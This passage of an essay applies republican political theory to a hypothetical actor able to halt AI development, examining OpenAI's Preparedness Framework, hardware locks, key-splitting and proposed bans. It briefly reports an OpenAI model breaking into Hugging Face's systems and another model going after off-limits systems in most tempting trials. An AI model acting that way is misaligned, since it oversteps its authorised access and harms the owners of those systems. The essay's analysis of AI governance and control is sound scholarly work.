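Later work has questioned how much changed in 1688 and how quickly. In *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), Gregory Clark examined returns on land and similar private assets between 1540 and 1800 and found no sign that the revolution had made private property safer. It seems to have been fairly safe long before. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that interest rates on government debt stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. In *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007), David Stasavage found that the cost of borrowing depended on which party was in power and was lower under the Whigs, who were closer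 to the government's creditors.

Clark's evidence does not settle the matter of royal debt, because a king might respect his subjects' land and still default on his bankers. The slow fall in interest rates is more relevant, because it suggests that even if a halting actor found a way to bind itself, investors might take decades to believe it, and laboratories would go on flattering it in the meantime. Stasavage's finding that lenders cared which party governed is the most damaging, because they would have cared less if they had fully trusted the new constitution as an external constraint. They seem to have judged how friendly the government was to them as well as how firmly the constitution bound it.

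### OpenAI's rule for halting its own work

AI developers have recently published rules about when they will stop their own work. None of them can halt everyone else's work, so none is a halting actor, but their rules offer a practical test of Hobbes's argument. OpenAI's rules are especially useful for this test because one of its models has now reached the level at which those rules called for a halt.

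OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to Fortune (2025), the company said then that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". It replaced this scheme in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability for each. If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

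In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked under the framework, on the ground that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. OpenAI added that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. A halting actor could not use this excuse, since it could stop any competitor.

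OpenAI decides for itself whether to amend the framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". These procedures may well stop a careless change. But everyone involved works for OpenAI or sits on its board, so the checks are all internal, like committees that Hobbes's sovereign could have set up.

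The framework was tested on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. The company now tightened security and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

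OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It restarted that run ten days later. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

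These events are some evidence that a company's own rules can affect what it does. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research, and without a written threshold it might have found it easier to carry on. But the events are weak evidence that the rules bound OpenAI. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued throughout, wherever OpenAI judged the controls strict enough. Whether this counted as the promised halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" a Critical standard, and it was working out the standard as it went along. It then decided that Astra had met the standard. Outsiders cannot easily tell what OpenAI would have done if it had badly wanted to continue, which is the case that matters for Lovett's idea of a reliable constraint.

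OpenAI was also changing the rules while it applied them. In 2025 it had said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In mid-August 2026, when it might already have had such a model, it still described the update as future work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about a system's risks, but OpenAI called that standard "aspirational". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by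 staff and another before release.

The 2026 changes have mostly made the rules stricter, while the 2025 changes were mixed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, found it better organised than the original. But it objected that OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". For republicans, though, the direction of the changes matters less than who could make them, because a company that can tighten its rules whenever it likes can usually loosen them too.

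OpenAI is not the sole judge of its own conduct. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union. It says that the separate Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Outside authorities may be able to enforce the legal requirements, but the additional practices rest mainly on the company's own will. OpenAI expects to update even the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written with regulators in mind, when its own processes change as well as when the law does.

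Another possible check comes from state attorneys general. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI about the kind of safety decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that the nonprofit body that controls the company on these matters must answer for those decisions. If the attorneys general are willing to enforce the commitments, they could place on OpenAI a weaker version of the check that Parliament placed on William III. A halting actor that no state could coerce would face no such check.

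### Could a machine hold the rope?

A halting actor might try to entrust its rules to something it could not persuade to relax them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make institutions far more stable than any so far. Human institutions drift because people die, their successors want other things, and old instructions become unclear. An AI system is a pattern of data, so an institution could keep many copies of it, compare them to detect errors, and restore an earlier version if a later one began to pursue different goals. They think such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer, if no outside power could disrupt it.

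The argument depends on the assumption that developers could reliably give an AI system the goals they intended. If they could, staff turnover would no longer be a reason to think that a halting actor must eventually abandon its rules. But bad rules would be just as stable, so a clause that required obedience to the director would be as secure as one that protected small laboratories.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a proposal closer to what the halting actor needs, which is that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would carry out crimes a human subordinate might refuse to commit. Rulers have always had to consider whether their soldiers and officials would obey an outrageous order. A halting actor that replaced its technicians with obedient machines would no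 longer face even that modest check. Law-following machines could restore it, and might refuse more consistently than people do. In tests that OpenAI reported on 1 September 2026, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after off-limits systems in 56 per cent of trials designed to tempt it, while Astra never did.

Even a perfectly reliable law-following machine would not solve the main problem, which is that the halting actor writes its own rules. O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind laws that generally come from someone other than the AI's user. If the halting actor amended a rule, the machine would simply enforce the new version. A treaty with the laboratories would stop the actor from repealing its promise but not from breaking it. Combining the treaty with a law-following machine, which would prevent breaches, might work, but only if someone other than the actor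 also controlled how the machine was trained and whether it could be replaced.

The rules could also be built into the chips that train AI models. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND describe two designs in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), written with export controls in mind. Under "offline licensing", a chip works properly only if its owner regularly obtains a new digital licence. In a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips, so its owner cannot add it to a much larger cluster.

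For a republican, these designs differ greatly, even if they prevent the same training runs. Whoever issues the licences can repeatedly decide whether a particular laboratory may continue. A laboratory that has bought a fixed set of chips is also limited, but it needs no further permission and so has no reason to seek anyone's favour.

Hardware constrains only what the actor does through that hardware. A chip might be unable to carry out an improper order to stop, but this would not help a laboratory if the actor could also cut its power or bomb its building. To bind itself in this way, the actor would have to give up every other means of halting a project, and other people would have to be able to check that it had. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, and whoever designed the next generation could rewrite the rule.

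### Who can change the machine?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouse and delivery workers managed by an algorithm that sets their workloads and can cut their paid hours or dismiss them. The workers typically have no way to contest its decisions. Some theorists see this as domination by a system. Most republican theorists would answer that people use systems to dominate other people, and would look for someone who can change the algorithm's settings. It helps to look for such a person when machines enforce the rules for halting AI development, too.

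If the actor can change the machine's settings on its own, Hobbes's argument applies in full, because reprogramming the machine is just another way of repealing the law. If some other single party can change them, the actor may be bound, but everyone else has a new potential master.

The power could instead be divided. Cryptographers can split a digital key among nine holders so that any change to the rules needs the approval of at least five. If courts, governments and scientific bodies in different countries held the shares, four could turn hostile and still be unable to alter the rules. This would be an external constraint, somewhat like the English settlement, in which no single body could change the terms of a loan. Lovett could accept it if it worked reliably and everyone knew about it. Pettit would want to know who had chosen the nine, and whether the people subject to halts had an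 equal share in controlling them.

Simpson's example of a slave with three masters suggests a further worry. No master is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could together. All three are kind, and none wants to interfere. Simpson argues that the slave still does as he likes only with their joint permission, and that he would be wise to stay on good terms with them. Laboratories would have a similar reason to seek the favor of the nine keyholders.

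Republicans can often answer such examples by pointing out that people who have never organised themselves are not a single agent. That answer would be less convincing here, because keyholders who met every year to consider amendments would already be organised to act together.

Simpson concludes that freedom always depends in part on the virtue of one's fellow citizens, since no arrangement of checks can do without it. A halting actor might argue that people may therefore rely on its own decency. One answer is that people would need to rely on much less decency if the keyholders controlled the rules. A single change of heart at the top would be enough to turn the actor into an oppressor, whereas five separate institutions would have to go wrong together before the rules changed.

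The remaining possibility is that nobody can change the machine, but this is hard to achieve. In 2016 investors put a large sum into The DAO, a fund that ran entirely on computer code recorded on the Ethereum network, and whose terms made the code the final authority. An attacker found a flaw in the code and drained about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency. Within weeks, most of the people who ran the network switched to new software that moved the money back. The code was unalterable only as long as enough people kept running it. A similar agreement among chip-makers and data-centre operators might undo a supposedly permanent halting rule, in which case their power would be the power to scrutinise.

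Hobbes held that the author of a law is whoever now keeps it in force. If the halting rule were permanent, nobody would be keeping it in force by choice, so on his view it would have no present author. This supports the earlier conclusion that living under a rule nobody can change is not much like having a master.

But the actor would have been a master until it switched the machine on. It could have chosen any limit it liked, and everyone with a stake in AI would have had reason to seek its favour. Both Pettit and Lovett can call that domination. By making the rule permanent, the actor would give up its power over everyone, but would also deprive them of any chance to correct what it had done with that power. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right about how long machines could preserve an institution's goals, the rule might outlast every state that now exists. Pettit's worry about later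 generations is strongest here, even if "domination" no longer quite describes their complaint.

A delay would be less drastic. Elster discusses delays as a constitutional safeguard against rash decisions, and they could also protect people from spiteful ones. If the hardware put the actor's amendments into effect only after ten years, a laboratory director who insulted the actor's leaders would have time to finish her project before they could use a new rule against it. On Lovett's account, this would reduce domination considerably. Pettit would say that the actor could still choose everyone's rules at its discretion, only more slowly. The delay would also be dangerous, because developers might discover a hazardous new method that the existing limit did not cover. The actor would therefore want an exception for emergencies, and whoever could declare an emergency would have most of the power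 that the delay was meant to remove.

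## How much would published halting rules leave to the actor's judgement?

Vague wording, like a wide emergency exception, can let an actor keep its power while following its own rules. Even if an outside body could enforce the halting rules, which is hard to reconcile with the actor's sole capacity to halt, it could hold the actor only to what the rules settle. The actor would decide everything else as freely as if it had published no rules.

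### What a rule has to be like

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller approached this problem by imagining a king called Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Lucy, in *The Rule of Law and Private Law*, lists the eight requirements that Rex violates: generality, promulgation, non-retroactivity, clarity, non-contradiction, possibility, constancy and congruence. A lawmaker must issue general rules, not just one order after another. People must be able to find and understand the rules. The rules must apply to future conduct, must not conflict or demand the impossible, and must stay the same long enough for people to plan around them. Officials must also follow them.

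A good drafter could satisfy the first seven requirements when writing the rules, but congruence depends on whether officials then follow them. Fuller thought the essence of the rule of law was that government should "faithfully apply rules previously declared".

Halting rules have to govern both the laboratories and the actor. "No laboratory may use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model" is a clear rule for laboratories, but it does not forbid the actor to halt a smaller run. To protect laboratories, the rulebook also needs a rule for the actor, such as "the actor may halt a training run only if it exceeds the limit". Similarly, speed limits protect drivers who obey them only because other laws forbid the police to fine those drivers.

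The philosopher Gerald Postema calls the principle behind this second rule reflexivity, meaning that law must govern those who govern. *Tempering Arbitrary Power*, Tamanaha's (2024) review of Postema's book *Law's Rule*, sets out two companion principles. Legality requires rulers to exercise all their power through law, and exclusivity allows them only the power that law gives them. Postema adds that anyone with a recognised legal claim must be able to take it to an unbiased tribunal that can order relief, and that officials and ordinary people must be ready to hold one another to the law.

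A halting actor could satisfy legality by ordering halts only under its rules. Exclusivity is harder to satisfy, since the actor could halt AI projects before it wrote any rules and could still do so if it repealed them. Reflexivity would require both a rule addressed to the actor and someone a laboratory could complain to.

Postema applies these principles to private organisations as well as governments, and Tamanaha objects that this asks too much of the rule of law, which historically mostly restrained rulers. The objection is reasonable for an employer with a dress code, but a company that alone could halt AI development would be much more like a ruler. In *The Rule of Law and Equality*, the legal theorist Paul Gowder also restricts the rule of law to states, partly because states have overwhelming force and people usually have no outside power to protect them from it. Within the field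 of AI, both conditions would be true of the halting company.

### Two real proposals

Two recent texts show how hard it is to write halting rules that leave little to judgement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous AI research. The team acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

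The other text is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

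Both proposals are for public authorities, not a sole actor. The department would work under a statute that only Congress could change, and Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of the treaty because its two leading members distrust each other. The wording is still instructive because a sole actor would have to put the same things into words.

### The trigger and the evidence for it

The bill's three triggers differ greatly in how much they leave to judgement. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the temporary pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. A developer can calculate a system's total before training starts, and an inspector can estimate it afterwards from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. People could still argue over what to count, such as whether to include the operations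 used to generate training data, but only within narrow limits.

The permanent ban has a vaguer trigger. According to Stan, it would cover a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. To apply the first criterion, somebody has to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, and the margin that counts as beating them. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead said "match or exceed" and also covered systems that could easily be modified to reach that level. An AI system that equalled people at most tasks without surpassing them would be illegal under the summary but not under the definition Stan reports.

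The third trigger leaves the most to judgement. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

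Even good evidence might not settle whether a system had that capacity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason asks whether a doubling counts as "greatly", which the bill leaves unclear. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason points out that, on that description, the bill would already outlaw the leading laboratories' models. An official could therefore cite the word "greatly" to spare a laboratory or the sponsors' statement to stop it.

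Capability triggers also raise a problem under Fuller's requirement that people be able to obey the rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to deceive humans and to modify its own functions among the traits that would make a system illegal. A laboratory may not know whether a model has these abilities until it has trained and tested it, and by then it has already developed and possesses the model. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A laboratory that was genuinely surprised by a model's abilities was probably not reckless, but a court would have to decide how much it should have foreseen. A rule that required laboratories to stop and report as soon as a named test revealed such a trait would be much easier to obey.

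The MIRI team's treaty combines the same two kinds of trigger. Its limit on the scale of training can be a number, but it defines dangerous research as research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence" or makes the agreement harder to verify. A great deal of ordinary computer science might advance towards superintelligence in some small way, so how much judgement this definition leaves depends on how closely the treaty's articles tie it to particular methods. The verification clause makes sense in a treaty between rivals, but it would be risky if a sole actor applied it. A new way to train models on scattered computers would make the actor's surveillance harder, and so might a new way to keep a laboratory's records private. The actor could then ban such work because it threatened the actor's control, even if it threatened no one's safety.

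If the only trigger for a halt were a numerical limit on computing power, the rules would stop some harmless runs and miss some dangerous ones. A compromise is to use the limit to decide which models to examine and published tests to decide which to halt. The actor would then use its judgement only to choose the tests, before it knows which laboratory will fail them.

### Who applies the rules

Under the bill, companies would submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and would need its final approval before releasing a system to the public. Roll Call also reports that a board of experts would give the department scientific and technical advice. Such advice can improve a decision without limiting the decision-maker.

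An approval requirement also lets an official stop a laboratory by not acting on its application. If the rule only banned runs above a limit, a laboratory below the limit could carry on until somebody showed that it had broken the rule. A halting actor could use the approval requirement to punish a critic without ever refusing an application. It would help if the rules listed the only grounds for refusal and set a date after which the laboratory may go ahead if it has heard nothing.

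Later writers added to Fuller's list partly because somebody has to interpret even a good rule. As Lucy recounts, H. L. A. Hart included impartiality and natural justice, which broadly means a fair hearing before an unbiased judge. Joseph Raz wanted independent, easily accessible courts that could review whether officials had met the other requirements. He also warned against letting the discretion of crime-preventing agencies pervert the law, and an actor with the power to halt AI development is, in effect, such an agency.

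Gowder's version gives the interpreter a usable standard. Officials must be reliably constrained to use force only when "good faith and reasonable interpretations" of existing and reasonably specific rules authorise it. They must also explain their decisions on request and let the people affected argue back. This standard allows for reasonable disagreement about what some rules mean, but it would rule out reading "operations" to include a laboratory's office computers just to bring the laboratory over the limit. Published explanations make such tricks harder to repeat, because an actor that has counted office computers for one laboratory will have to count them for laboratories it favours, or explain why not. But if the actor is the only judge of its explanations, it can still accept a bad one.

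Even rules that fail to restrain an actor can give people new grounds for complaint. Lucy distinguishes someone who uses power without any warrant, such as a mugger, from someone who exceeds a warrant they have. In 1717 the French Regent's men imprisoned Voltaire in the Bastille. Its guards had legal powers, but none to hold Voltaire. They could hold him anyway because they ran no risk that anyone would apply the law to them, so showing that they had exceeded their powers would not have freed him. Without published rules, a laboratory could complain only that the actor had no business halting anyone. Once the actor publishes rules, the laboratory can also show that a particular halt exceeded them, which gives critics something definite to organise around.

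### Emergencies, amendments and the end of a halt

A rulebook for AI probably needs an emergency exception, because nobody can list in advance every way in which a project could become dangerous. How much the exception leaves to the actor's judgement depends on what an emergency declaration allows and for how long. Suppose the actor may halt any project for 72 hours by declaring an emergency, after which the halt lapses unless an outside panel confirms it. This design relies mostly on the panel to limit the actor's power, since a spiteful actor could stop a laboratory's project for only three days without the panel's agreement. The rule would also have to forbid a new declaration on the same facts, or the actor could keep renewing the halt indefinitely.

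Fuller's requirements of constancy and non-retroactivity apply to amendments. A training run may take months and cost a lot of money, so an actor that can lower the limit halfway through can ruin a laboratory that obeyed every rule when the run began. A simple safeguard is to judge each run by the rules in force at its start. The actor would resist this if it learned during the run that the old limit was too high, and sometimes it would be right to. It could then use the emergency procedure, but it would have to persuade the panel.

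The bill's short history shows how quickly the people who write halting rules can change their minds about what to halt. In November 2026 Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term once and doesn't define it. Legislators who change their minds still have to persuade a majority of their colleagues, whereas a sole actor could change its published rules without anyone else's agreement.

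Deciding when a halt ends gives the actor just as much power as deciding when it begins, though it gets less attention. Stan reports that the bill's pause would start at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The government would control both conditions, even though they sound factual. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by hiring slowly, and one that liked AI could end it sooner by declaring a thin set of rules clear enough. A sole actor with a similar clause could prolong a halt by not completing its own administrative work.

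Another of Sanders's bills, introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, avoids that problem but puts no limit on how long the halt may last. It would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This clause meets Fuller's requirement of clarity, because nobody could doubt whether Congress had passed such a law. But the rule "This halt ends when we announce that it has ended" would be equally clear, and it would leave a halting actor completely free to decide when to end the halt.

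The MIRI team's treaty would last until AI development can proceed without the risks the treaty is meant to prevent, which include human extinction, misuse and geopolitical instability. Taken literally, this condition might never be met, since no technology is free of all risk of misuse. If it means only that the risks must be acceptably low, somebody has to decide what is acceptable. A fixed end date would remove this judgement but might allow dangerous development to resume. A better compromise may be a halt that lapses after, say, two years unless the actor shows an outside body new evidence for renewing it. The actor would then have to justify continuing the halt, and the laboratories would not have to prove that their work was safe.

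### A rough measure

An invented example shows how vague wording and weak enforcement combine. Suppose a halting actor makes 100 decisions about whether to stop a project. In 80 of them a clear threshold settles the answer, and in the other 20 the rules are too vague to settle it. When the actor tries to depart from a clear rule, outside enforcement prevents it nine times in ten. The share of decisions that depends on the actor's will is then

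1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

So 28 of the 100 decisions depend on its will, 20 because no clear rule covers them and about 8 because enforcement would fail.

In this example, better drafting would reduce the share more than better enforcement. Raising the number of clear cases from 80 to 95 would reduce it to 14.5 per cent, while enforcement that worked 99 times in 100 would reduce it only to about 21 per cent. But better drafting would be worth much less to a laboratory if enforcement worked only half the time, because the same improvement would reduce the share only from 60 per cent to 52.5.

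If no outsider enforces the rules, or if the actor can change them immediately without anyone's agreement, all 100 decisions depend on the actor's will, however precise the thresholds are.

Lovett might think 28 is too high, since he accepts discretion if it is guided by known goals and officials must answer for how they use it. If an outside body could overturn a halt that served no safety purpose, some of the 20 unclear cases would involve judgement but not arbitrary power.

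If the actor alone had chosen the rules, Pettit would think 28 too low and would count all 100 decisions. A court might protect every run below a limit of 10²⁵ operations, but the actor could have set the limit at 10²⁴, and nobody subject to it had a share in that choice. Better drafting and enforcement could reduce the measure from 28 to zero, but Pettit's count would stay at 100 because the actor would still have the power to choose the rules.

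The measure is also crude because it counts every decision equally, although the stakes may differ greatly. Suppose the 80 clear cases are university projects costing $1 million each and the 20 unclear ones are commercial projects costing $1 billion each. More than 99 per cent of the money would then depend on the actor's will. If the unclear cases were all trivial, very little of it would.

It also treats enforcement as equally reliable in every case. Courts and treaty partners may enforce the rules perfectly when the actor hardly cares about the outcome and fail when it cares most, so enforcement can be reliable on average and still fail in the few cases that matter. A halt can also do its damage before anyone reverses it. A small company that wins its appeal after six months may have lost its staff and investors by then.

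The most serious omission is the decisions that the actor never has to make. A laboratory that stays far below the limit because it fears how the actor might read a vague clause does not appear among the 100. If every cautious laboratory did the same, the actor would face only easy cases and its score would improve, even though its power would affect laboratories more than before. An investigator would need to ask laboratories what they had decided not to try.

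### Rules that bind everyone except the actor

The measure also does not account for whom the rules cover. A halting actor might publish a precise limit and accept perfect enforcement of it, while exempting its own AI work. The exemption would violate Postema's principle that law should govern those who govern, but there could be a good reason for it. The actor may need advanced AI to find hidden projects, much as police may have to break the speed limit to catch a speeding driver.

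Gowder offers a way to tell good exemptions from bad ones. On this account, rules are general if officials could justify every distinction the rules draw between people to everyone concerned, using public reasons (roughly, reasons that people could accept as equals). The need to find hidden projects might justify an exemption for detection systems that met the same safety standards as everyone else's, but it would not justify letting the actor sell products that its competitors could not build.

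Exemptions do not have to be explicit. The main example in Gowder's *Generality and hierarchy* (2016) is the literacy tests that Southern states used under Jim Crow to keep black Americans from voting. Gowder argues that even if officials had given the tests fairly to people of every race, the tests would not have been general, because the states had denied black citizens a decent education. Those citizens could understand the law only as a statement that they were unfit to vote, not as a duty they were able to fulfil. The states could have complied with the rule of law by either abolishing the tests or providing the education, so one cannot tell whether a law is general just by reading it.

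Suppose the halting actor lets anyone with a certified secure facility train above its limit. The rule names nobody, but the actor owns the only such facility and will not sell others the equipment to build one. Gowder contrasts the literacy tests with a law against driving while blind, which is justifiable because the state did not cause the blindness. The actor can fairly refuse laboratories that fail to qualify because they have been careless about security, but it cannot justify the rule to laboratories by pointing to a failure it caused. It would have to drop the requirement or give them a real chance to meet it.

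The comparison is limited because the tests implied to people that they were inferior members of their own political community, and a rich AI company that fails a security inspection suffers nothing like that. Researchers in poorer countries might have a more similar grievance if the rules implied that nobody like them could ever be trustworthy.

A rule can apply to its author without restricting anything the author wants to do. Gowder quotes Anatole France's joke that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Similarly, an international agency that builds no AI would give up nothing by following its own limit. An actor with an AI business would give up a great deal, so it would have a reason not to set the limit lower than necessary. But it might also set the limit just high enough to allow its own next project.

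The sponsors' summary of the American bill provides that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, with no explicit exemption for the government. American courts, however, usually presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government, so whether the ban covers federal agencies might depend on the word "entity". If neither word covered them, the authority charged with destroying other people's superintelligence could lawfully build its own.

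For a sole actor, such an exemption would also weaken the other protections over time. Its own systems would keep improving while everyone else's stood still, and it would get better at evading inspectors, outmanoeuvring courts and defeating technical locks. In the invented example, outside enforcement worked nine times in ten. If a few years of unrivalled progress reduced that to five in ten, the number of decisions that depended on the actor's will would rise from 28 to 60, even if the published rules stayed the same.

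## Can a halt be controlled by those subject to it and still be binding?

Better drafting and enforcement do not answer Pettit's complaint that the people subject to the rules have no share in choosing them. The obvious remedy is to give them a share, but a halt on AI development has to hold even when people badly want to continue, perhaps because a rival seems to be ahead or the next model might help cure a disease. If people can lift the halt whenever they wish, they may lift it at exactly those moments, but if they cannot, they seem not to control it.

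A halt could bind every laboratory even though humanity as a whole could lift it, just as a tax law binds every taxpayer even though parliament can repeal it. This removes part of the difficulty, because Hobbes's argument that nobody is bound by a law he can repeal at will applies only to whoever holds the power of repeal. Republicans have no general reason to want the people as a whole to be bound, since the people are supposed to be in charge. The practical worry remains that the people would lift the halt in a weak moment.

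### Instructions given in advance

Andrea has this worry about herself when she gives someone the key to her alcohol cupboard and asks them to return it only after she gives 24 hours' notice. Her instruction contains a rule and a way to change it. She can't use the key to act on a wish that passes within a day, but she can get it back if she still wants it after that. The instruction can bind her while she controls it because it restricts her short-term wishes and leaves her longer-term ones in charge.

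The people subject to a halt could do something similar. Suppose they set a limit on computing power and tell the actor to change it only if a majority asks for the change in two votes held a year apart. A lasting majority could then change the limit, but not one that panicked about a rival's breakthrough and calmed down before the second vote. If such a panic occurred in one year out of five, independently of the year before, both votes would fall in panicky years only once in 25 times. Moods tend to last, so the actual protection would be weaker.

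Lifting a halt should arguably take longer than imposing one. Lifting it too early may be impossible to undo, because nobody can recall a dangerous system once others have copied it. People can still end a halt that has lasted too long, although by then some patients may have died for lack of a drug that AI would have discovered.

The period of notice cannot be very long. If Andrea had told her friend to wait forty years, she would spend most of her life under the will of her younger self. There is no exact length at which notice stops being a form of control, but people who ask for a change should at least be able to expect to live under the new arrangement.

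Rome gave its dictators instructions that limited their power, as Rost recounts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). In an emergency the Senate could grant one man full authority, but for no more than six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Rost attributes the institution's success partly to conditions outside the instructions. A dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, his community expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he had not.

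### People who never gave the instruction

Andrea gives instructions only about herself, but a laboratory director who voted against the limit on computing power has not instructed anyone to enforce it. Niko Kolodny thinks this kind of problem has no solution. As Pettit reports, Kolodny holds that a state's authority would stop being alien to a citizen only if its commands became commands she gave herself. Pettit agrees that this is impossible, so he asks only for shared control that protects each citizen.

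Equal votes alone do not provide that protection. Simpson imagines a gang that attacks one of its members. The victim may have had as much say as anyone else in what the gang does, but he does not control the attack. Simpson also doubts that a tiny share of influence over a collective decision gives anyone control, even if everyone's share is equal. In a worldwide vote, the director would have one vote among several billion, and AI developers would always be a small minority.

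What the people can order therefore matters more to her than her vote. If they can only set limits that apply to everyone, she is like a citizen who dislikes a tax, but she is like the gang's victim if they can also order the actor to close her laboratory.

People born after the vote have not instructed the actor either. But if a people can uphold a restriction by leaving it in place, as Pettit holds, later generations control a halt through their own power to change it, regardless of how their grandparents voted. Merely putting up with a halt is not enough to uphold it, however. Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century writer, argued that subjects could bring down a despot by withdrawing the taxes and obedience he depends on. Pettit replies that the subjects may have no plan for doing this together, so none of them can count on the others. Similarly, a generation that had lived quietly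 under a halt for thirty years would have upheld it only if there had been a known way to lift it and the actor would have complied.

The actor may also have taken its power before anyone instructed it. Suppose Andrea's friend had taken the key without asking, and she had then told him to keep it and return it on a day's notice. He now holds it on her terms if he would have given it back at once on demand. If he would have kept it regardless, her instruction only describes what he had already decided to allow.

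An actor that built its halting capacity first and then held a worldwide referendum on its rulebook would face the same question. The vote would give people control only if a "no" would have made the actor dismantle its capacity or accept different terms. A "yes" would show, at most, that people had consented once. Pettit compares three theories that base a state's legitimacy on the will of those it rules, and concludes that only the one requiring control ensures that individuals are not dominated. An actor that began without popular control could still become non-dominating, as a state can, but only if people gained the power to prevail over it in a disagreement.

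### The subjects of a worldwide halt

Pettit's account gives control to the people who are subject to a power. Republicans can count everyone as subject to a halt, not only the laboratories that the actor is likely to halt. A law against burglary applies to everyone, including people who have no wish to burgle, so everyone should share control of it. A rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size likewise applies to every person on earth. If only those laboratories had control, the people with the strongest interest in lifting the halt would be in charge of it.

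Pettit has usually approached global questions through states. In *Legitimate International Institutions*, he argues that international agencies can dominate the states they regulate, just as states can dominate individuals. Democratic control helps make a state legitimate in relation to its citizens, and he asks what could do the same for an agency in relation to states. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), he assumes that the world will still have many separate states. His ideal is that no state should dominate its own people, and that no other state, international agency or multinational corporation should dominate a people as a body. An actor with the power to halt AI development could take any of these forms.

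This suggests a chain of control: people direct their governments, and the governments together direct the halting actor. The chain fails wherever a government dominates its own people. Researchers under a dictator, for example, would be represented in the vote by the person they most needed protection from.

It is also unclear how to make the governments' shares equal. If every state had one vote, each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would have more than 100,000 times the share of each of India's 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would correct this, but India and China would then together hold about a third of the votes, and China's government does not face competitive national elections.

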